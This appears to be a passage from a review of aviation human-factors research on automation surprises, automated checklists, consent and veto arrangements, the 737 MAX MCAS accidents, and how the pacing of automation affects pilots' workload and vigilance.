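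Billings also described an early exception to the rule that pilots move the switches. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, then entering service, reconfigured its own systems after certain hardware failures, which left the crew with less to do.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how coordination between pilots and automation breaks down. In 1997, they and Billings published a handbook chapter called "Automation Surprises".

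### How a surprise develops

Suppose a crew expects the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet, but the autopilot has changed to a mode that will not stop the descent there. The descent looks normal, so the crew discovers the problem only when the aircraft goes below 10,000 feet.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found this pattern repeatedly. The misunderstanding may begin with a pilot's wrong entry or with a mode change the automation makes on its own. Crews generally notice it when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly rather than from the displays, and by then they may have too little time to recover. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the pilot doesn't fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

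The displays often show the change, but pilots miss it. In the review *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, US Air Force officer Olson (2001) explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits look at particular indications to confirm what they expect, so they are less likely to see a change they don't expect. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. Pilots often don't check for this because they don't know it will happen.

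The crash of an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990 followed the same pattern. According to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Because the aircraft was so close, this also triggered a mode that reduced the engines to idle. The pilot probably did not expect a mode change and so did not look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

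### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots could follow and predict the automation. Twenty airline pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the type and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilots did. The researchers also asked the pilots questions during quiet parts of the flight.

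Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but they did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle is still pushing the thrust levers forward, so the levers advance again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Sixteen pilots left out disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of them understood how it worked but had not applied what they knew, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

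Later, eight pilots selected the automatic approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down.

The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The guidance disappeared from the main flight display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time this precisely, but the delay suggests that removing an indication is a poor way to alert pilots to a failure. When an automated checklist hides its completed steps, as the Delft prototype did, the pilot must also notice that something has disappeared.

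Sarter and Woods designed the flight to expose gaps in pilots' knowledge, so its results can't show how often surprises happen in ordinary flying. Pilots were also only asked about the aborted takeoff, and a pilot who felt the levers move forward might have worked out why. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a full simulated flight on the later, more automated A320 and found that pilots still experienced surprises. Pilots seemed to intervene late, or not at all, on more occasions, possibly because the automation did more by itself and its parts depended more on one another.

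### How often it happens

Surprises are fairly common on ordinary flights but seldom serious. *Automation surprise*, by De Boer and Hurts, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three a year. The typical pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same survey further. In 90 per cent of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Dekker expect each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

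These figures are probably weak evidence about automated checklists for failures. Most of the surprises happened in routine operations, where a crew usually has time to resolve them. A crew may have less time during a failure, and some checklist steps are hard to reverse. The survey also couldn't count surprises that pilots had forgotten or automation errors that nobody noticed.

### Displays, knowledge or ordinary uncertainty

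Researchers disagree about why surprises happen. Woods and Sarter put much of the blame on displays that contain the right data but take effort to interpret. Sometimes the data is missing altogether. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues describe a simulator session with two recently certified aircraft types whose airspeed sensors became blocked one after another. Neither aircraft alerted the pilot to the first blockage. After the third, one of them indicated that the standby airspeed display had failed, although it was the only correct one. The automation kept following the false speed and, in a descent, would accelerate the aircraft beyond its design limits. Even a pilot who knew the system very well could have been misled.

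The pilots' answers about the aborted takeoff suggest that their mental models, meaning their understanding of how the automation works, were faulty. To answer correctly, they had to know that the autothrottle would keep pushing the levers forward at 40 knots. A clearer display might have reminded them, but most did not understand the rule. Sarter and Woods argue that poor feedback and faulty mental models reinforce each other, because without good feedback pilots can't learn from experience that their understanding is wrong.

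*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a formal definition of mode confusion that allows for both causes. Under this definition, mode confusion is a mismatch between the safety-relevant behaviour that the operator can sense and the behaviour that the operator's mental model predicts. Designers can reduce the mismatch by improving the display or making the automation easier to understand, and airlines can reduce it through training.

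In a third view, from Rankin, Woltjer and Field, surprise is a normal part of making sense of an uncertain situation. People fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then they revise that understanding. De Boer and Dekker tested this view against Parasuraman and Manzey's model, in which pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it.

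De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sense-making view explains automation surprise better than too much trust does. If too much trust were the cause, they argue, a surprise should sharply reduce it, and pilots should depend on alarms or colleagues to discover the problem. But 59 per cent of pilots said their trust had not changed after their last surprise, and 89 per cent said they had noticed the problem themselves. Alarms accounted for 7 per cent of discoveries and the other pilot for 5 per cent.

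De Boer and Dekker's evidence on causes is weaker. Pilots could name several causes for their last surprise, and 63 per cent included a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count most of these answers as misunderstandings by the pilot, because aircraft systems rarely fail. They may be right, but the most common answer supports their theory only after they have reinterpreted it.

De Boer and Dekker's percentages also seem to have different bases. They report that 38 pilots, or 12 per cent, blamed too much trust in automation. That is 12 per cent of the 315 causes named, but 38 is 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunctions must be a share of surprises, because 63 per cent of 315 is about 198, which is more than the number of surprises. If the 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of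 knowledge. In any case, pilots who trust automation too much may not realise it. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports limit the findings, and that pilots may prefer to remember problems they solved themselves.

For a fixed checklist, the display probably matters most, because the pilot can read the steps in advance and is mainly unsure how far the software has got and whether each step has worked. The pilot's knowledge matters more when the checklist branches or a step affects other systems.

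### Several actions between two glances

Suppose software is shutting down the left engine of a twin-engine airliner, with five seconds between steps. The pilot sees the sequence begin, then turns to a radio call and looks back after 20 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | What the software does | What changes in the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Disconnects the autothrottle | Nothing adjusts thrust to hold the speed |
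| 5 | Pulls back the left thrust lever | The left engine slows and speed begins to fall |
| 10 | Cuts off fuel to the left engine | Its generator and hydraulic pump stop, which sets off two warnings |
| 15 | Switches off the left air-conditioning unit | Less air flows into the cabin |

When the pilot looks back, the speed is low and still falling, and there are two new warnings. Each change could have come from any of four steps or from something unrelated. If the pilot had looked after every step, there would have been only one step to consider for each change. The speed is harder still to explain because it has two causes: the left engine stopped producing thrust, and with the autothrottle disconnected, nothing increased thrust on the right.

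A pilot who still expects the autothrottle to hold the speed may suspect that the right engine is failing too. The pilot might also mistake the generator warning for a second fault and open another checklist for it. The pilot could respond to the wrong problem even if all four automated steps were correct.

Watching each step would make the causes easier to see, because the generator warning would appear just after the fuel cut-off and the speed would fall just after the thrust lever moved. A pilot who looks away has to work out these connections from knowledge of the aircraft's systems, and Sarter and Woods found large gaps in pilots' knowledge of one of them.

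### Returning to the cockpit

A pilot who returns from a rest has to reconstruct the whole sequence of events. A hydraulic pump may be off because it failed or because the software switched it off, and any pilot who was on duty may also have moved some of the switches. Sarter and Woods note that when several people can operate a system without one another's consent, each has more trouble keeping track of what has happened. The effect of the next input can depend on this history.

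Some of the evidence may also have disappeared. Suppose software runs the Boeing 737 checklist for overheated bleed air and switches off an air-conditioning unit because the warning light is still on. The light then goes out, so the returning pilot sees a unit that is off and no warning, which looks like a mistake. To judge whether the software chose the right branch, the pilot needs to know whether the light was on when it chose.

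A log of past actions, like the recall function at Cranfield, would help the pilot answer some of these questions. The pilot would still need to know why the software took each step and whether it worked, and would need time to work out how the steps fitted together as well as to check each one. The Cranfield pilots who took over a half-finished checklist had a smaller version of the same task.

A slower pace would do little for a pilot who was away throughout, because the pilot would miss every step whether the sequence took three seconds or a minute.

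### Telling speed from silence

Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expects, so it can also happen when an event unfolds slowly.

Woods and Sarter give an example in which ice or engine trouble gradually makes an aircraft harder to keep level. The automation compensates silently, so the crew may not notice the problem until the automation is close to its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. A human pilot at the controls would probably have mentioned the growing effort, or a colleague might have seen it.

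A fast sequence may surprise pilots less if they know it is coming. Most of the Delft pilots, who started the software themselves, felt they knew which switches it had moved, whereas a much slower countdown still surprised one pilot at Cranfield. This suggests that a clear expectation can matter more than a slow pace, but the trials differed in too many other ways to establish this.

None of these studies separates the effect of a sequence's speed from the effect of not announcing it. Sarter and Woods varied neither in their 737 experiment, De Boer and Dekker did not ask pilots about pace, and the trials of automated checklists did not compare speeds. The theory gives good reason to expect a slow, unannounced sequence to cause more surprise than a fast one the pilot knows about in advance, but researchers have not yet tested this directly.

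Woods and Sarter warn that a sound for every automatic adjustment could become a nuisance and distract a crew from something more serious.

A short interval between steps also limits how far ahead a pilot can look. In *Automation Surprises*, Trescott (2026) advises pilots to stay ahead of their aircraft by knowing the "next two things" they need to do, down to the buttons they will press. A pilot who knows an automated checklist's next two steps can see up to 20 seconds ahead if the steps run ten seconds apart, but only one second ahead if they run half a second apart. To keep the pilot ahead at that speed, the software would have to announce the whole sequence before starting it.

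## Stopping a sequence before it does harm

A pilot who knows what the software will do next may see that it is about to make a mistake and need to stop it. Designers can make the software wait for the pilot's approval before it acts, which is called consent, or let it act unless the pilot objects in time, which is called veto. The Cranfield countdown was a veto. The Delft button was a form of consent, though the pilot approved a whole sequence at once instead of each switch separately.

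### When silence counts as agreement

Consent and veto are neighbouring levels on a scale from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The scale has ten levels, from a human who makes every decision to a computer that acts alone and chooses whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6, it informs the human of the action it has selected in "plenty of time" to stop it. When Parasuraman and colleagues restated the scale in 2000, level 6 gave the human only a "restricted time" to veto the action. A pilot would find these very different to work with, but neither version gives the time in seconds.

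If the pilot can only veto a step, the switch moves when the timer runs out, whether the pilot has checked the step and agrees with it, is talking to air traffic control, or has passed out. If the system must wait for the pilot's consent, a distracted pilot delays the checklist but doesn't approve anything.

If the pilot checks a wrong step before it happens with probability *a*, and the check reveals the mistake with probability *c*, the chance of stopping the step is *a* × *c* under either a veto or a consent arrangement. Under a veto, *a* falls when the pilot is busy or the countdown is short, whereas under consent it falls only when the pilot approves a step without checking it.

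Suppose checking reveals 80 per cent of mistakes. A pilot who checks 70 per cent of steps before their countdowns end will stop 56 per cent of the wrong ones. If the pilot must approve each step before it runs, and checks every one, that rises to 80 per cent. But a pilot who approves steps out of habit and checks only half of them will stop 40 per cent, fewer than with the countdown.

Requiring consent also delays correct steps. If the pilot finishes a 40-second radio call before consenting, an overheating engine runs for another 40 seconds. If the pilot is unconscious, the checklist never starts. A veto is easiest to justify when doing nothing is more dangerous than doing the wrong thing. The Cranfield pilots did not think this was true of their engine.

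### What pilots miss when they approve

Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred automation that waits for their consent or automation that acts by itself. The pilots strongly favoured consent, most often because it kept them in control. They became more willing to let automation act by itself when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. An engine shutdown gives pilots reasons to want either one, because they are busy but the task is critical.

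In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to a series of air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or intervene.

The conflicts were of two kinds, as defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects or carries out the instruction in an undesirable way.

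Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do. In the terms used above, consent can raise *a* but does little for *c*.

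Olson reports that some pilots in the simulator work had a system that loaded each clearance into the flight computer and autopilot controls for them. They knew less about the current state of the aircraft and were less likely to notice that a "descent" would take them upwards. When the aircraft began to climb, they intervened late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

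Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in automation. The second result is surprising, because sceptical pilots might be expected to check more carefully. Perhaps they used the automation less and so had a poorer idea of what it would do.

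These pilots had to predict how a flight computer would interpret an instruction, which is harder than comparing a switch with a line of text. Consent should therefore work better for a fixed checklist. A checklist step with side effects poses the most similar problem, because a pilot who approves cutting off fuel to an engine may not expect to lose a hydraulic pump as well.

There is little direct evidence that requiring consent works better than allowing a veto. One experiment with a simulated unmanned aircraft compared the two and found no significant difference in performance, workload or situation awareness.

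### Handing over a task or having it taken

Even if asking pilots for consent doesn't reveal mistakes, it might help them keep track of what the software is doing. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators. In a desktop simulation, the aviators tracked a target with a joystick, responded to warning lights, tuned radios and balanced fuel between tanks. When a computer model estimated that their workload was too high, the software either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking. When workload was low, it either offered to return a task or returned it without asking.

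Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions, with voluntary or forced handoffs and with or without an extra panel showing the workload estimate and handoff thresholds. The researchers occasionally froze the simulation to ask questions, and tracked where the pilots looked.

| Average result | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, panel | Forced, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
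| Knowing current readings (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Predicting what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Looking time spent on the fuel task while automated | 12% | 18% | 14% | 33% |

The aviators understood the situation much better with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones. Some of this advantage comes from the test itself, which included a question about which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People remember a switch better if they pressed it themselves. But the advantage is still useful, because a supervising pilot needs to know which tasks have been automated. The aviators knew current readings slightly better with forced handoffs, and the type of handoff made no significant difference to overall workload.

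Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs by default, with forced ones only for emergencies. They also recommend hiding the extra panel during demanding phases of flight, because they conclude that it raised workload and harmed awareness. The averages they report don't fit well with hiding the panel. With it, pilots understood the situation less well but were better at predicting what would come next. They also scored higher on multitasking and on responding to the warning lights, the only two workload measures on which the panel made a significant difference. Designers of automated checklists should not take this study as a reason to show pilots less.

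The aviators spent less time watching the fuel task after a voluntary handoff. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as well-founded trust. However, they had set the automation to score only about 80 per cent on most tasks, so it made mistakes that a pilot who looks less often is less likely to catch. The aviators also couldn't object to the forced handoffs, so the study can't show how a countdown would have compared.

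### The reaction times behind a certificate

Any countdown rests on an assumption about how quickly a pilot can respond. Aircraft manufacturers make similar assumptions when they show regulators that a failure will not be catastrophic, because the outcome often depends on the pilot responding correctly in time.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how unrealistic these assumptions could be. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle.

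The MCAS accidents are relevant because the software repeated an automatic action that the pilots had to notice, understand and stop. However, MCAS was a flight-control function, not an automated checklist. It displayed no steps or countdown, and the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with normal use of the controls, immediately trim away the extra force, and follow memorised procedures if necessary. Trimming means adjusting the stabiliser so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, under which the heavy control forces after a failure would not last for "any significant duration".

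In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots, however, had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

### More than twenty commands in six minutes

On the Lion Air flight, a faulty sensor on the captain's side read about 20 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed the nose back up with switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

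Pilots could stop or reverse an MCAS command at any time with the trim switches, but Boeing had designed the system to issue another command five seconds later if the sensor still read too high. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS issued more than 20 commands, an average of at least one every 18 seconds.

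For most of that time the captain kept the aircraft under control. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, describe how he countered one software command after another without telling the first officer what he was doing. After 21 commands he handed over control. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Neither pilot had identified what was moving the stabiliser.

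The crew also had other problems. The faulty sensor continuously activated the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Alerts appeared because the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the captain called for the memorised actions for unreliable airspeed, the first officer did not respond, and he later had trouble finding the checklist. Barshi and colleagues think both were probably symptoms of severe stress.

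Boeing had not tested for this combination. Its simulator trials moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the sensor fault or the alerts it would cause, so the test pilots had one clear symptom to respond to. Designers could easily repeat this mistake with an automated checklist by timing how quickly pilots respond when they have nothing else to do.

A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several automatic commands, they noticed the pattern and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew to their destination trimming by hand. So pilots could solve the problem, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

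On the 737, the most natural way to stop a runaway stabiliser is to pull the control column against it, which normally trips a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the electric trim. Boeing made MCAS bypass this switch because MCAS had to operate while the pilot was pulling back. The same pull would stop a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, and the pilots could not tell which one was moving the stabiliser.

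Olson describes a similar struggle before a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. The copilot had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, so the autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to push it down. On that version of the aircraft, pushing on the controls did not override the autopilot. The pilots needed to disconnect it but did not realize this in time.

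### What the rules now ask for

The NTSB issued seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing's safety assessments to consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect the way pilots recognize and respond to it. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported, the NTSB also called for similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft and for "robust tools and methods" to validate assumptions about pilots. It asked for diagnostic tools to help crews see which problem to deal with first.

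A broader US certification rule, section 25.1302, already required cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously in ways that matter to the crew, and to let the crew intervene in a way appropriate to the task. It would be hard to argue that the Cranfield timer meets the first requirement, because it counted down to both the software's actions and the pilot's, or that a half-second interval meets the second for any step the pilot is meant to check beforehand. The rule doesn't set a minimum time, however, so a manufacturer and a regulator would have to agree on what is appropriate.

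Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, which Congress passed in 2020, the maker of a new airliner will have to show that its design uses realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to non-normal conditions. The maker must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus on human factors. The requirement takes effect once the FAA issues related regulations. According to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*, the FAA aimed to publish revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

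This law would probably cover an automated checklist with a countdown, because the countdown assumes a response time. The maker would then need measurements of how long pilots take to check, not just pilots' estimates like those used at Cranfield.

### Stopping is not undoing

After the second MCAS command, the Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the trim cutout switches and apparently used them. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The switches had also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots would normally have used to correct the stabiliser's position.

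The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim commands from the pilots about 32 seconds before impact, so the electric trim was probably on again, perhaps because the pilots needed it. Five seconds after those commands, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Stopping an automated checklist would likewise leave the aircraft in whatever state the software had reached. How much this matters depends on the last step:

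| What the software has just done | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle | Reconnect it, or set the thrust by hand |
| Pulled back a thrust lever | Push it forward and wait several seconds for the engine to respond |
| Cut off fuel to an engine | Restart the engine, which takes much longer and may fail |
| Disconnected a generator's drive | Nothing the pilot can do; maintenance staff must reconnect it on the ground |

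The earlier condition for checking a step, *s* + *p* ≤ *d*, assumes that the pilot must stop it before it happens. For a reversible step, the pilot may still have time afterwards. Let *u* be the time needed to reverse the step and *h* the time between the step and any real harm. The pilot can then correct a mistake if

*s* + *u* ≤ *d* + *h*

Suppose software switches off the wrong hydraulic pump half a second after announcing the step, and the loss of pressure would become dangerous a minute later. The pilot needs ten seconds, eight to check the step and two to switch the pump back on, and has 60.5, so even the Delft pace is safe. Now suppose the software shuts down a healthy engine after a five-second countdown, and the aircraft can cope without that engine for 20 seconds. The pilot needs 68 seconds, eight for the check and 60 for the restart, but has only 25. These numbers are only illustrative,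 but they show why a single interval for every step makes little sense. When a step is irreversible, the pilot has to finish the check before the software acts.

A half-finished sequence can be worse than a finished one or none. If a pilot stops an engine shutdown after the software has disconnected the autothrottle and pulled back one thrust lever, the aircraft will lose speed until someone adds power. The pilot may have been right to object to the next step but must now urgently deal with the loss of speed. The display would need to show which steps the software had completed and what the pilot must do to make the aircraft safe.

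Switching off automation can also remove help that the pilot had not noticed, such as an autopilot keeping the wings level. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 whose crew disconnected the autopilot after an engine lost power in cruise. The control force they then needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before they recovered.

Pilots may therefore hesitate to use a stop command that turns everything off, as the one at Cranfield did. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) says that, with emergency stops in general, people tend to let the process run if stopping it leads to a long restart. People who do stop it may also forget to switch the system back on. In Olson and Sarter's survey, more than 75 per cent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming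 it, which suggests that taking manual control was not their main difficulty.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* proposes a temporary interruption as an option between letting a system run and shutting it down. After a preset time, the system would resume by itself and signal that it had done so. A pause like this would have let a Cranfield pilot examine one switch without giving up the rest of the software's help. But the automatic restart is risky in a cockpit. Pilots of the 737 MAX could also interrupt MCAS temporarily with the trim switches, but it resumed after five seconds whether or not they had understood the problem. A checklist that restarts on a timer would likewise give a pilot only a fixed time to think.

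## What fast and slow pacing do to workload

Whether a pilot can check an automated step and stop it in time also depends on how much other work there is. Engineers often express workload as a ratio:

workload = time required ÷ time available

A pilot with 30 seconds of work to do in a minute has a workload of 0.5. When workload exceeds 1, some of the work has to wait or go undone. Cockpit designers commonly try to keep it below about 0.8, which leaves a margin for the unexpected.

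The ratio helps explain why the Delft pilots finished their checklists sooner with automation but did not report less effort. Suppose a failure takes 800 seconds to handle by hand and keeps the pilot busy for half that time, a workload of 0.5. If software takes over 200 of the pilot's 400 seconds of work and the pilot finishes in 400 seconds, the pilot is still busy half the time, so the workload is still 0.5.

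Thomas found lower workload with more automation, but the experiment didn't vary how fast the software ran, so it doesn't show whether a faster sequence feels easier.

When software sets the pace, the share of the pilot's time needed for checking is the time per check divided by the interval between steps. If each check takes eight seconds, checking needs 160% of the pilot's time when steps are five seconds apart, 80% at ten seconds and 40% at twenty. The slower pace frees time only if the pilot looks away between checks.

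### When the machine sets the speed

Psychologists have studied this problem in factories since at least the 1950s. Self-paced workers start the next item when they are ready, while machine-paced workers get it when the conveyor belt delivers it. Reuben Conrad and other researchers found that machine-paced workers miss items even when they can manage the belt's average speed, because nobody takes the same time over every item. A self-paced worker who finishes one item quickly can spend the time saved on a slower one, but a machine-paced worker loses much of that time waiting for the next item.

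The same thing can happen with a checklist. Suppose a pilot has six steps to check. The fourth check takes 12 seconds and the others take three seconds each, for a total of 27 seconds. If the software performs a step every five seconds, the sequence lasts 30 seconds, three more than the pilot needs. The first three checks finish in time. The fourth begins at 15 seconds and ends at 27, seven seconds after the software has acted. This delay makes the last two checks finish five and three seconds late. Half the steps happen before the pilot has finished checking them, although the workload is only 0.9.

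A 12-second interval would be long enough for the slowest check, but the checklist would then last 72 seconds and the pilot would spend 45 of them waiting. A pilot who could start each step when ready would finish in about 27 seconds without missing anything.

Machine pacing can also strain workers. In the 1970s, Gunn Johansson and colleagues compared Swedish sawmill workers whose machines set the pace with others at the same mill who had more control over their work. The machine-paced group had higher adrenaline levels and more psychosomatic illness. Their jobs were also more repetitive, and they did them for years, so the study is weak evidence about a pilot who supervises a checklist for a few minutes. The finding about missed items applies more directly, because a single slow check is enough to cause the problem.

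### Detecting rare mistakes in a stream of events

A pilot supervising a checklist watches for a rare wrong step among many correct ones. Psychologists call this a vigilance task. Norman Mackworth studied vigilance in the 1940s because radar operators were missing targets. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step every second and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

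Later experiments varied the event rate, which is how often the observer has to inspect an event, whether or not it is a signal. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett showed people either five or 30 events a minute, and people detected a much smaller share of the signals at the faster rate. Raja Parasuraman found that performance was most likely to decline over time when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory.

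Vigilance researchers commonly count more than 24 events a minute as a high rate. The Delft software moved up to 120 switches a minute. The Cranfield countdowns allowed six to 12 steps a minute, well inside the slow range. On this evidence, a pilot should catch more mistakes at the Cranfield pace, especially if the display also shows what each step should be, so the pilot doesn't have to remember it.

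The comparison has limits. Vigilance experiments usually last at least half an hour, and the signals are often faint. An automated checklist may be over in seconds, before anyone's attention has time to fade, and a wrong step may be obvious to a pilot who looks at it. But a certified checklist would make mistakes far less often than signals appear in these experiments, and people detect rare signals less reliably than common ones.

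Vigilance research also suggests that continuously watching a long countdown is demanding for a pilot. Joel Warm and others found that people rate vigilance tasks as hard and stressful, even though the tasks seem undemanding.

### A planner that keeps asking

The closest experiments on automation that sets a supervisor's pace come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One operator at a computer commanded several simulated unmanned vehicles, which searched an area, tracked targets and destroyed hostile ones. Planning software could produce a new schedule within seconds. At set intervals, if the software had found a better plan, a button turned green and a sound alerted the operator to compare the new plan with the current one. The operator could accept the new plan, reject it or try to change it.

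Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested fixed intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds between prompts. Frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance. Some operators ignored the prompts and asked for new plans when they chose, and they were also busier and performed worse than those who went along with the software. About 35 per cent of participants found the planner frustrating. Operators generally could not wait the full 120 seconds before looking at a new plan, possibly because they were bored.

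A follow-up experiment, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), gave operators a dial to set the interval between prompts themselves. Each of the 29 participants completed three 15-minute sessions, which started with intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could choose any interval from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off.

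| | Started at 30 seconds | Started at 45 seconds | Started at 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who never changed the interval | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Median interval over the session (seconds) | 30 | 45 | 93 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.69 | 2.76 |
| Targets found and time spent tracking them | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Fewer | Most | Fewer |

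Clare and colleagues found that the starting interval no longer affected workload when operators had the dial, whether they measured workload by self-rating or by the share of time operators were busy. They conclude that people who can adjust the tempo can regulate their own workload. That is plausible, but many operators kept the interval they were given. If designers put a similar dial on a checklist, many pilots would still work at the default pace.

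It is harder to explain why operators found fewer targets when they started at 30 seconds. On average, they looked at new plans equally often and were equally busy whatever the starting interval, and the average interval they chose was unrelated to any measure of performance. Frequent prompts may have interrupted operators even when they did not respond. Each session also used a different scenario. Clare and colleagues describe the scenarios as similar in difficulty, but any differences could have contributed if the scenarios were not evenly spread across the starting intervals.

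Designers can't use these experiments to decide how many seconds to leave between checklist steps, because comparing two schedules for several vehicles is a much bigger task than checking a switch. Ignoring the planner was also fairly safe, since the vehicles carried on with the last plan the operator had approved. If a pilot ignores a countdown, the software moves the switch. A prompt that comes too soon is therefore probably more harmful in the cockpit, although nobody has compared the two settings directly.

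### Too little to do

When automation runs slowly, a pilot with nothing to do may stop paying attention. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) questioned 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots as they flew an arrival into New York in a simulator. Every two minutes, the pilots were asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, another part of the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. They had to cross two points on the route at assigned altitudes, one of them also at an assigned speed. They could let the flight computer manage the descent or plan it themselves and enter each altitude.

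| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the descent themselves | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Computer managing the descent | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an assigned altitude or speed | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the assigned altitudes and speed | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the automation controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |

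With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as the designers had hoped. More automation did not make their minds wander more. Unrelated thoughts were more common when the flight was going well and when the pilots weren't operating the automation.

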